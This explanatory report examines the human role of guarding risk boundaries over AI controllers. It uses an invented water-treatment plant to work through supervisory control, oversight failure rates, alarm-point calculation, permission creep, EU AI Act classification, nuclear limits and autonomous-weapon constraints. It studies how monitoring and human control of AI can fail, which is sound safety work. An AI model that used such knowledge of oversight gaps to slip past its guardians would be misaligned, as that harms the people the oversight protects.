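# The human role as guardian of risk boundaries in systems of people and intelligent machines

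## What it means for a person to guard a risk boundary

People increasingly share their work with machines that choose their own actions, as pilots do with flight computers and programmers now do with AI coding agents. A hybrid system consists of people and intelligent machines that carry out a task together, along with the rules and equipment that connect them. When a hybrid system can hurt someone, the organisation that runs it usually makes a person or group the system's guardian. The guardian is responsible for keeping the danger acceptable by keeping the system within its risk boundaries, and has the power to intervene.

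A risk boundary is the line beyond which the people responsible no longer accept the chance or severity of harm. Because the boundary is a judgement, instruments cannot measure it directly. Engineers therefore choose measurable operating limits that the system must not exceed in normal use, and set them inside the boundary. They also choose an alarm point, the value at which equipment alerts the guardian, early enough for the guardian to act before the system reaches the boundary.

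"Guardian of risk boundaries" is an informal name for a job that two established terms already describe. Engineers have written since at least the early 1980s about supervisory control, in which a person directs and watches a machine that does the moment-to-moment work. Laws and standards use "human oversight" to mean that people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks.

### The water plant and its people

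The running example is an invented water plant that adds chlorine to river water before pumping it to a town. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much is itself harmful. An AI controller reads the sensors and resets the dose every minute, making 480 decisions in an eight-hour shift. One guardian is on shift, with a screen, an alarm and the means to disconnect the controller and set the dose by hand.

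People often confuse her role with three others. The operator does the task. Here that is mostly the controller, along with the technicians who keep the tanks full and the pumps running. The users are the households that benefit from the task by drinking the water. The auditor, such as an inspector who reads the dosing log every quarter, checks the work afterwards. An inspector who finds a bad dose from March can make another less likely, but by then people have already drunk the water. Only the guardian is responsible for intervening while the water is still in the plant.

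One person can hold several of these roles, sometimes without noticing the change. If the controller fails and the guardian starts setting the dose by hand, she has become the operator. *Embodied Supervision* (2024), a study of displays that convey a machine's commands through touch, makes the same distinction. It treats a supervisor as someone who cannot edit the machine's command and can only take over from it, which suspends the supervisory role. If a plant has only one guardian on shift, taking over leaves nobody guarding when something has already gone wrong.

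### Supervisory control

The classic account of the guardian's work comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, started with the simplest case, a single loop in which a person reads displays and moves controls. He then put a computer between the person and the process, which creates two loops. In the low-level loop, the computer takes sensor readings from the process, does its calculations, and operates motors or valves. In the high-level loop, the person sets subgoals and the computer works automatically to meet them.

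At the water plant, the low-level loop runs once a minute. The high-level loop runs whenever the guardian changes the target, which might happen twice in a shift or not at all.

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a workshop at which nine specialists tried to define supervisory control. They described people who set the starting conditions for a computer, receive information from it and occasionally adjust it, while the computer closes the control loop. Two of their conclusions matter for a guardian. A supervisory system can never be completely closed, because the person must keep the ability to set subgoals. Supervisory control also reduces people's manual work, but it depends on their decisions and is vulnerable to errors in them.

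What does the person actually do? Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, quote the five-part list that Sheridan gave in 2012, and it transfers easily to the plant:

1. Plan, away from the live process: decide what chlorine level to aim for, and how that changes when the river is muddy.
2. Teach: put the plan into the controller as targets and restrictions.
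3. Monitor: watch the automatic dosing to see that it goes as planned, and detect failures.
4. Intervene: take over once the controller has reached its goal, or interrupt it in an emergency and give it a new goal.
5. Learn: use the experience to do better next time.

The 1984 version had six steps because Sheridan then counted discovering a failure separately from monitoring. That distinction has some merit, since a guardian can watch a screen faithfully for eight hours and still miss the reading that shows a failure.

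The steps also feed back into each other. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes a short loop in Sheridan's scheme from intervening back to teaching, and a longer one that passes through learning to a new plan. A guardian follows the short loop when she enters a new target during a storm, and the longer one if she later argues that storms need their own dosing plan.

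Sheridan's five-stage scheme was built around autopilots and industrial robots, so it may not fit current AI. Park and colleagues tested it on programmers who supervise coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised. The five stages became seven: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (turning repeated guidance into something reusable). The sample is small, and the researchers showed participants Sheridan's scheme before they drew, though they told them not to feel bound by it. The similarity between the two schemes is therefore weak evidence that the old one holds. The differences are more informative, because the developers made them after seeing the original. Reviewing finished work became a separate stage for agents that decide how to carry out a task. The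 water controller has far less freedom to decide, and the original five stages suit it well.

*Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), an essay that looks back from the mid-1980s, compares the supervisor of a machine to a human boss, who specifies goals and constraints and leaves the execution to a subordinate. Sheridan already saw AI researchers starting to work on planning, and suggested that the last human role was "perhaps" deciding "what is good and what is not". His support for this was that nobody he knew claimed a computer could do it. How much harm a town should accept from its water is a question of value, so on Sheridan's view the risk boundary is among the last things that people would hand over.

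### Control and oversight

Supervisory control describes the work but doesn't distinguish the parts that prevent harm from those that only record it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that regulators and standards bodies blur this distinction by using "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. The paper defines control as operational work that people or technical mechanisms do before or while a system runs, to prevent failure. Oversight either happens after the fact or is part of policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them, or create incentives to avoid future ones.

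They build partly on a 2017 study of company boards by Cullen and Brennan, which distinguishes control from oversight slightly differently. In that study, control combines observation with the capacity to act directly, while oversight works through indirect observation and may or may not lead to an intervention.

The guardian at the water plant oversees when she watches the chlorine reading and controls when she disconnects the controller. Manheim and Homewood place operational oversight after the fact, but they also add a category of "active" oversight, in which a person monitors the system in real time and intervenes. That category conflicts with their definition based on timing. Cullen and Brennan's distinction between acting and observing is easier to apply to somebody on shift. Under either definition, oversight that is meant to prevent harm needs control behind it, because a guardian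 who can see the dose climbing but has no means of stopping it can only observe.

Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure for cases where nothing better exists, which is to multiply three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the plant's sensors pick up 90 per cent of the ways dosing can go wrong, that the guardian notices 80 per cent of the faults they pick up, and that she corrects 90 per cent of those she notices in time. Then

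0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648

and about 35 per cent of faults get past her. A flawless stop button would raise the result only to 0.72. The multiplication is crude (it treats a trivial fault and a poisoning alike), but it shows why a strong power to intervene cannot rescue a guardian who misses things.

Their paper also gives the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. A manager can accurately describe it either as a machine plus a person who oversees it from outside, or as one system with a person inside. Under the definition of a hybrid system used here, the person is inside, so a tired or badly informed guardian is a fault in the system, just as a broken sensor is.

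### Which loop, and where the person stands

Much writing on AI describes a person's role by its relation to "the loop". A person in the loop approves each action. A person on the loop watches and can step in. A person in command decides whether and how to use the system.

If the guardian at the water plant had to approve every dose, she would make 480 approvals a shift. At 30 seconds each, they would take four hours, with half a minute between one decision and the next. Nobody would do this well for long, so she is on the loop, and the plant manager, who decides whether the controller runs at all, is in command. Some processes are too fast even for a person on the loop. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injection in a car engine, where engineers have to build the limits into the machine beforehand.

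The meanings of "in the loop" and "on the loop" vary. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), which compares defence and transport, uses "in the loop" only for constant and uninterrupted physical control, a much stricter condition than approving actions one by one. It uses "on the loop" as this report does, to mean that a person can override the system or intervene. When a system is described as having a human in the loop, it therefore helps to check what that person does.

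They should also ask which loop it is. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes an information loop, which keeps a person aware of what is going on, from a control loop, in which sensor data flows one way and instructions flow back. An automated alert gives a person only information. If the water plant's screen showed every reading but the disconnect switch was in an office across town, the guardian would be in the information loop but not the control loop. Manheim and Homewood describe the opposite failure, in which a person's job is to approve a decision that the computer has in effect already made, putting a veneer of human judgement over an automatic process. A person in the loop therefore does not necessarily have more influence than a person on it. Scales of autonomy, which rank systems by how much they do without a person's decision, have the same problem.

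### Neighbouring uses of the words

Research on hybrid intelligence has different aims from those of a person guarding a risk boundary. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) defines hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people instead of replacing them and reaches goals that neither could reach alone. It sets four research challenges, which are to build systems that collaborate with people, adapt to them, behave responsibly and explain themselves. *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (Prakash and Mathewson, 2020) uses a much broader definition, which includes any system that uses both kinds of intelligence at any point in its life. Under this definition, a program that recognises cats is hybrid because people collected the pictures and debugged the code, and the paper concludes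 that practically all AI systems are hybrid.

Neither definition identifies the systems that need a guardian. The cat program may run without anyone involved. The water plant might fail the stricter test, since a competent engineer could dose chlorine without help, yet it needs guarding. For the guardian, it matters that people and machines carry out the task together, whether or not the combination is more intelligent than its parts. Akata and colleagues point out that continued adaptation is in tension with safety and reliability, so it needs constraints. If the plant's controller keeps learning after commissioning, it may come to behave differently from the one the guardian trained on.

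The closest role to a guardian in the management literature is the "sentinel". In *Designing AI Systems With Human-Machine Teams*, Saenz, Revilla and Simón drew on more than 20 case studies and sorted human roles by how serious the risk is and whether the decision is closed (known variables, rules fixed in advance) or open. A closed, low-risk decision needs only a foreman. A closed, high-risk decision needs a sentinel, who stays aware of the situation and steps in when events go beyond what the machine can handle. For open decisions, the person is a coach if the risk is low and a companion if it is high. Routine chlorine dosing needs a sentinel. An upstream chemical spill that the rules did not anticipate would move the dosing decision towards the open, high-risk category, where Saenz and colleagues leave final authority with people.

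In some designs, the machine is the guardian. *Toward AI Standardization* (Huang, Lo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Guardian AI" for cars and electric scooters that stays in the background while a person drives, takes full control when a crash is imminent, and gives it back once the danger has passed. It cites Toyota's Guardian system, in which the human driver steers and the software can override. Rakova and Chowdhury found that Sheridan's diagram fits even a film recommender, whether the user supervises the model or the model supervises the user. From here on, "guardian" means a person or a body of people.

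### What a definition of the role has to settle

Whoever writes down the guardian's job for the water plant has to state the system's purpose, including which river conditions the controller was built for, because a guardian cannot recognise misuse without knowing the intended use. They have to set limits that specify how much chlorine is too much, how little is too little, and for how long. They must also decide what the guardian monitors and at what value the alarm sounds. Finally, they must say what she may do on her own authority, how quickly, and what safe state the plant should end up in. A safe state is a condition the plant can hold without harming anyone while people work out what to do.

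The fifth is responsibility, which is easy to leave out. Manheim and Homewood provide a template for documenting how people supervise an AI system. It has entries for the risks, the human involvement, the ways the method can fail and the plan for reviewing it, but no separate entry for who is responsible when it fails. They acknowledge that accountability goes beyond oversight and control. At the plant, somebody has to decide whether the guardian is responsible for every bad dose on her shift, or only for those she had the information, time and authority to stop.

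## Stating what the system is for

Suppose the water plant's controller cuts the chlorine dose by a third one night. The guardian can see the change on her screen, but she can't tell from it whether anything is wrong. Dirt in river water uses up chlorine, so if the river has cleared, a smaller dose kills the same germs and the controller is doing its job. But if somebody has set the controller to save chemicals, the cut may be letting germs through. She can only tell these cases apart if she knows what the controller is for.

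"Safe water" is a correct answer, but it gives her nothing to check. "Hold the reading at 1.0 milligrams per litre" is easy to check and leaves out the reason. She needs both, and the steps that connect them. With invented figures, the chain for the plant looks like this:

- Purpose: give households water that is safe to drink, and only then keep the cost of chemicals down.
- Goal: expose the water to enough chlorine, for long enough, to kill germs without leaving a harmful amount in it. Among the doses that do this, use the cheapest.
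- Task: read the sensors every minute and reset the dose to hold 1.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre where the water leaves the treatment tank.
- Permitted actions: speed up or slow down the dosing pump. The controller may not change the flow of water, its own target or the alarm settings.

Putting safety first means that the controller compares costs only among doses that disinfect properly. If engineers combine safety and cost in a single score, a change in prices can lead the controller to choose a weak dose. Suppose a proper dose costs €400 a day and a weak one €340, and the engineers add a €70 penalty to the weak dose for its risk. The controller chooses the proper dose, at €400 against €410. If the price of chlorine doubles, it chooses the weak dose, at €750 (€680 plus the penalty) against €800. Under a strict order of priority, the controller rejects the weak dose whatever chlorine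 costs. Someone still has to decide what counts as disinfecting properly, since no dose removes every risk.

### Intended purpose in EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, the purpose that counts legally is the one the provider puts in writing. The provider is the company that puts an AI system on the market, or into service, under its own name. The company that runs the water plant would normally be the deployer. *Label Me This* (2026), the law firm Jones Walker's account of separate EU guidelines on transparency, describes the deployer as whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how they use it, even without technical control over it.

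Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, including the setting and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales materials all count as evidence of that purpose. If the supplier claims in a brochure that the chlorine controller can handle any river, it has widened the purpose, whatever its engineers intended. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) ask providers to describe the system's functions and envisaged use unambiguously.

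Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that a provider can expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. At the plant, an example would be a technician leaving the controller running while the chlorine sensor is out for cleaning. The supplier did not intend this but could predict it from how technicians ordinarily work.

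A deployer that changes a system's purpose can legally become its provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways this can happen: rebranding a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The company that made the change then takes on the heavier duties of a provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, warns that original suppliers outside the high-risk areas may also have to help their customers comply, and calls for clearer limits on that obligation.

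### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The European Commission published its draft guidance on 19 May 2026 to help companies and regulators decide which systems are high-risk. It isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, says the Commission aims to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still referred to draft guidance on 12 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The delay matters less because the obligations for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027.

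In the draft, the European Commission takes the view that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and so does not affect whether its use is on the high-risk list. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so appointing a guardian follows from the classification and does not avoid it. The degree of human involvement can still help a provider show that a listed system qualifies for an exemption, for instance because the system only does preparatory work for a human assessment, but adding a person is not enough on its own.

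The draft's examples are less clear than its general rule. The Commission counts a system that detects anomalies in electricity grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown. It also lists grid anomaly detection as outside the category when a human operator checks the results and the system only enriches the operator's decision. The stated uses differ, since the exempt system is partly meant to improve future operations. Even so, the exemption appears to depend partly on the operator's presence, which should not matter under the general rule.

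The chlorine controller would be high-risk only if a member state has identified the plant's operator as a critical entity and the controller is a safety component. The Commission excludes systems that only optimise efficiency or cost, and asks whether a system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks of physical harm. A chlorine overdose could hurt people without damaging the infrastructure, which suggests that the controller is not a safety component. But the high-risk examples for water include a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, which seems much closer to preventing a bad dose, and none of the examples covers dosing itself. A supplier that sold the same software only as a way to save chemicals would find it easier to argue that it is not high-risk, so the order of priorities in the stated purpose could determine the plant's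 legal position as well as its doses.

The Commission also addresses agentic systems, which carry out linked actions towards a goal. When several components together serve an intended high-risk purpose, the Commission treats them as one system, and an exemption that one component might have had on its own no longer applies. A supplier could not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the chlorine controller into a forecasting agent, a recommending agent and an agent that operates the pump.

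### Does the machine follow the purpose?

A controller can fail to act on its purpose even when that purpose is well written. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test for this in their 2018 paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The system's behaviour should match those reasons in ordinary conditions and also change when the facts change what the reasons call for. A companion condition, tracing, concerns the people who can answer for what the system does.

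The plant's treatment tank holds 500 cubic metres, and water normally passes through at 1,000 cubic metres an hour, so the chlorine has 30 minutes to work. Engineers gauge disinfection by multiplying the chlorine concentration by the contact time:

1.0 × 30 = 30

One evening a large fire increases demand, and the pumps double the flow. The contact time falls to 15 minutes, so the product of concentration and contact time falls to 15, half of what the designers planned for. The controller holds the concentration reading at 1.0 and meets its target for the whole shift. Bringing the product back to 30 would take a concentration of 2.0, which costs more and isn't required by the controller's task.

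The controller fails the tracking condition because the flow of water directly affects how well germs are killed but has no effect on the dose. The hybrid system might still pass, because a guardian who knows the purpose can see the flow double, work out what it means, and either raise the target or ask for slower pumping. If she knows only the task, she sees a steady 1.0 and has no reason to act.

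Competent engineers would add the flow to the task. They would then have to add temperature, because chlorine works more slowly in cold water, and acidity, which also affects how chlorine works. Each addition helps, but no finite list shows that the controller would respond properly to a fact that nobody thought of. The condition is therefore more useful as a question to ask about a design than as a test for certifying a plant.

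The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons are relevant. A controller that trims doses to protect the budget is responding to a reason the plant manager has, but households have a stronger reason against trimming them. The written purpose settles the conflict at this plant by putting safety first. The people in command chose that ranking, however, and the tracking condition doesn't establish whether they chose correctly.

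### How permission spreads

A system's purpose can also change without anyone rewriting it. Suppose the supplier sells the controller as an advisory tool for cutting chemical costs. It recommends doses, and the guardian enters them by hand. After two months of good recommendations, the manager lets it set the dose on quiet nights. By the sixth month it sets every dose, because switching back each morning is a nuisance. In the ninth month someone connects it to the stock records so that it can warn of shortages, and a later update lets it stretch the remaining chlorine when a delivery is late. A tool approved for saving chemicals now has authority over how well the town's water is disinfected.

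Each step looked reasonable compared with the one before, and nobody compared the last with the first. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) may help explain this. It describes "qualification attrition", in which assumptions and uncertainties drop out as an analysis passes through summaries and briefings to the person who approves it. The approval can be unsound even if everyone along the way does competent work. The article is a theoretical synthesis without experiments, and it concerns executive decisions more than machine permissions, but permissions could easily lose their qualifications in the same way. For example, "It may set doses on dry nights, with the guardian at her screen" could become "it may set doses at night" in the handover notes, and then "it sets the doses".

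This history also has legal consequences. On the Commission's draft reading, the original advisory tool looks like an optimisation system, which is outside the high-risk category. The version that sets every dose is much harder to describe that way. If it counts as a safety component and the operator is a critical entity, the operator has changed the intended purpose and taken on the duties of a provider, possibly without being able to say when. A plant can reduce this danger by giving each permission an end date and including its conditions in the permission itself. Anyone who wants to extend the permission must then return to the original purpose instead of looking only at last month's practice.

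### Systems without a single purpose

All this assumes that a system is for something in particular. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can draft a letter to a customer, write code or recommend a chlorine dose. Its developer may have had none of these uses specifically in mind. Without a single purpose, a guardian seems to have no standard for judging a deviation.

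The usual reply is to set the purpose for each deployment, or even each task. If a water company uses a language model only to summarise maintenance logs, the purpose is clear, and the model clearly deviates from it if it changes a pump setting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar idea in the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, which uses "use-case profiles" to adapt its guidance to particular sectors.

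The European Commission's draft puts pressure on providers to state what their systems are for. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service won't help if the provider's examples and marketing promote it.

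The reply works well for a narrow deployment but much less well for an agent that chooses its own steps. "Find ways to lower this month's chemical bill" is a clear purpose for one task, but it doesn't settle whether the agent may email suppliers or test a lower dose, so the permitted actions have to be specified elsewhere. Separate deployments can also cause harm in combination. Suppose one agent schedules the pumps to save electricity and another manages chlorine stocks, and together they shorten the contact time and weaken the dose. The Commission's rule on linked components applies when the components together serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. Nobody intended this combination, so it's doubtful that the rule would cover it.

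The reply helps the model's developer least, because the developer must judge the risks before most deployments exist. Ziosi and colleagues argue that risk managers must look beyond intended uses, but they find the methods for anticipating misuse immature, especially for models whose capabilities depend on prompts and connected tools. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Customers then modify the models, and the legal scholar Hacker calls the legal implications highly uncertain.

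In one area, EU law already looks beyond the purpose a provider states for its system. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act prohibits systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the ban on supplying such a system applies if producing this material is its intended purpose. It also applies if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Usage restrictions are only one of the safeguards that lawmakers list, and William Fry doubts that a provider could rely on contractual terms alone. A water company that gives a general-purpose agent access to its dosing pump has a similar problem, because a written rule against high doses doesn't prevent the pump from delivering them.

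## Setting the limits

The dosing pump delivers whatever its settings allow, so somebody has to turn "safe to drink" into readings, spaced far enough apart for a person or a machine to act. The people responsible for the plant set the risk boundary at 4.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre (all figures here are invented), and no water should leave the tank above that level. They set a lower operating limit of 2.5, the highest level the controller may aim for in normal use. That is high enough for an evening like the one with the fire, when the doubled flow called for 2.0. The alarm point lies between the operating limit and the risk boundary.

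The plant needs a similar set of lines for too little chlorine, which work the same way with the signs reversed.

### Working out the alarm point

An alarm at 4.0 would come too late, because the chlorine goes on rising while the guardian responds. Suppose the reading is A when the alarm sounds and then climbs at a steady rate r. After a response lasting T minutes it has reached A + (r × T), which must not exceed the boundary. Rearranging gives the latest safe value for the alarm:

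alarm point = risk boundary − (fastest credible rate of change × total response time)

Suppose the fastest credible fault raises the reading by 0.1 milligrams per litre a minute. The guardian takes 3 minutes to notice the alarm, 4 to judge whether it is real and 2 to act, and the plant takes another 3 to react. The response lasts 12 minutes in all, so

4.0 − (0.1 × 12) = 2.8

and the alarm must sound by 2.8. An earlier alarm would give her more time, but if it sounds much below 2.5 it will go off when the controller is doing what it should.

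The formula is only as accurate as its inputs. Engineers have to judge what is "credible", and might base that on a pump stuck fully open. They should use the response time of a tired guardian at four in the morning. If they use her average from daytime drills, about half her responses will be slower than that, even in drills. Three minutes is also a short time for the reading to react in a plant whose tank takes half an hour to pass water through. If the reading took 15 minutes, the whole response would last 24 minutes and the alarm would have to sound by 1.6, which is below the level that the fire called for. Sensor error also reduces the margin. If the sensor can read 0.2 too low, the alarm has to move down to 2.6.

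### Pressure towards the boundary

A correct alarm point can become wrong even if nobody changes it. The best-known explanation comes from *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) by Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. He pictures people at work as moving within a space that has three edges. The organisation fails economically past the first edge, and the workload becomes unacceptable past the second. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, beyond which people lose control of the hazard.

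Inside this space, people have some freedom in how they do the job, and they keep trying small variations. Rasmussen compares these to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from economic failure, and workers look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from overload. He expects these pressures to cause a systematic drift towards the third edge. If people cross it and cannot get back, an accident may follow.

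Suppose the water plant's manager saves a salary by giving the guardian a second site to watch. She now takes 6 minutes to notice an alarm instead of 3, and her whole response takes 15 minutes. With the alarm still set at 2.8, the worst fault takes the reading to 4.3. Separately, the night staff, tired of false alarms, raise the alarm setting to 3.2. With both changes, the same fault takes the reading to 4.7, though neither change has a visible effect on an ordinary night.

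Rasmussen argues that hazardous plants are particularly prone to this because they have several defences. When one lapses, the others still prevent an accident, so nobody notices. His main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes the ship's stability, the design of the berths, excess passengers, time pressure and the crew's working patterns. People in separate departments made the decisions behind these conditions, each trying to save money locally, and none could see how the decisions combined. He concludes that if a safety measure had prevented the final mistake, another mistake would very likely have triggered the accident later.

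The model is based on accident investigations and field studies, and it doesn't measure how fast organisations drift. The investigations are also biased toward failure, because they leave out companies that faced the same pressures and kept their safety margins. The model therefore gives a plant good reason to recheck its limits regularly, but no basis for deciding how often.

Rasmussen warns that people adapt to a wider safety margin and use it up, citing research on anti-lock brakes. Safety campaigns counter the pressure to cut costs, but only while they continue. He thinks the most promising approach is to identify the boundary explicitly, make it visible to the people working near it, and let them practise there. Working close to a known boundary, he says, may be safer than demanding a large margin that erodes unpredictably. The plant could apply this by showing the guardian how many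 minutes remain before 4.0 at the present rate of rise. Somebody should also time her responses in unannounced drills and recalculate the alarm point whenever her duties change.

### Nuclear reactors

US nuclear regulation has a separate name for each kind of limit. Under eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations, a reactor's operating licence includes technical specifications derived from its safety analysis. The NRC, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of an analysis that uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch. The specification then limits the pressure to 1,325. The main categories are:

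- Safety limits apply to the readings that matter for keeping intact the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one, the operating company must shut it down, notify the NRC and wait for permission to restart.
- Limiting safety system settings trigger automatic protective devices. Engineers must choose them so that the automatic action corrects the problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit.
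- Limiting conditions for operation state the lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant may run. If essential equipment falls below that level, the company must shut the reactor down or follow a permitted remedy, even if every reading is normal.

The protective settings follow the same logic as the alarm-point formula but use a machine's response time instead of a person's. For plants that reprocess nuclear fuel, the regulation also accepts an alarm followed by manual action, which is the guardian's situation. Names vary even within US nuclear law. A newer part of the eCFR uses "operating limits" for values that, if exceeded, could lead to the loss of a required safety function, so these limits are closer to the point of harm than the water plant's 2.5.

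The water plant could usefully copy the limiting conditions, for example by requiring two working chlorine sensors and a guardian with no other site to watch whenever the controller is running. These conditions protect the 12 minutes on which the alarm point depends. The regulation also requires tests, calibration and inspections, which can reveal a failed device before a fault exposes it. These checks are a practical answer to Rasmussen's worry about defences that decay unseen.

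In an emergency, reactor licensees may take reasonable action that departs from a licence condition or technical specification. NRC's *Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications in an Emergency* proposed to clarify this, and the resulting exception is section 50.54(x). Under section 50.54(y), the lowest-ranking person who may approve its use is a licensed senior operator, as NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains.

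A newer version, in eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, sets out the conditions in full. The action must be immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection. Approval must come before the action, and at some newer types of plant a generally licensed reactor operator can give it.

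The exception lets someone who is likely to be nearby make the decision, since calling head office would use up the response time. But running above the operating limit still leaves less time to respond to a fault. Suppose sewage enters the river and the guardian gets approval to raise the chlorine to 3.0, above the limit. The fastest credible fault would then raise it to 4.0 in 10 minutes, two minutes less than she needs to respond. The alarm at 2.8 would already be sounding, so somebody would have to watch the reading continuously until the dose came down.

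### Automated vehicles

A car can stay within its speed limit and steer well while driving in conditions its designers never planned for. Engineers therefore also limit the conditions in which it may operate. SAE International, which sets the standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function. These can include the type of road, the speed, the weather, the time of day and the traffic. A manufacturer might build a feature for dry motorways in daylight at up to 100 kilometres an hour. On a snowy road, the same car is outside its domain even if it is driving well.

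The alarm-point formula also works for distance. Suppose the domain ends where the motorway does, the car is travelling at 25 metres a second, and a driver needs 10 seconds to take over (an optimistic figure, since handing control to a driver is difficult in itself). The car must alert the driver at least 250 metres before the end:

25 × 10 = 250

The car can ask the driver to take over before the motorway ends because a map shows where it stops. But a bank of fog isn't on any map, so the car may be inside it before the driver can respond. If the domain excludes fog, the car needs some way to reach a safe state by itself.

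The car also has to detect that it is leaving the domain. Speed and position are easy to measure, but a machine cannot identify "light rain" until someone defines it in terms its sensors can detect. If the sensors cannot detect a condition, a person has to. The water plant could define a domain for its controller in the same way, for instance river water below a certain muddiness and above a certain temperature. Equipment could then check the conditions of use in the controller's intended purpose, and outside those conditions the guardian would set the dose herself.

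### Autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes limits for machines whose exact actions users can't predict. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention after a person activates them. A sensor triggers the strike when it detects something that fits a general profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore can't know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where.

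This creates a legal problem, because the ICRC holds that the law of armed conflict makes people responsible for judging whether an attack is lawful, and that they cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. If a commander does not choose the individual strikes, she has to assess beforehand every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The ICRC argues that she can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. For example, a weapon active for 24 hours over 100 square kilometres covers 100 times the area for 144 times as long as one active for 10 minutes over a single square kilometre, so far more can change, including who is in the area.

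The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict. It would limit the types of target for all other autonomous weapons, and the duration, area and scale of their operation. Militaries could use them only where no civilians are present, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

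Most of these limits resemble current practice as the ICRC describes it. Militaries typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC worries that these restraints are loosening as militaries develop swarms and use AI in targeting. Outsiders can't easily check how far this has gone. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how involved people were in a particular attack.

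Governments have moved some way towards limits of this kind. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* had already proposed restricting targets, duration, area and scale. A UN group of government experts later used similar wording in CCW GGE LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a negotiating draft under which states "should" restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make autonomously. According to Anews, the group agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument before the November 2026 review conference, but left its legal status open.

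The conference, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a binding protocol remains possible, and that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call to negotiate an instrument the month before the conference.

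At the conference, around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a proposal by seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, to open negotiations failed.

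States also disagree about what the agreed words require. In a UN transcript, Turkey's delegation says that references to human control in the experts' final report create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Limits on time and area are harder to reinterpret than "control", because anyone with access to the records can check how long a weapon was active.

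### Limits that a machine should enforce

The alarm-point formula shows when a guardian cannot protect a limit in time. Suppose a stuck valve could raise the chlorine by 0.25 a minute instead of 0.1. With a 12-minute response,

4.0 − (0.25 × 12) = 1.0

and the alarm would have to sound at the plant's everyday target. It would never be silent. No amount of training would solve this, so a machine has to do the guarding.

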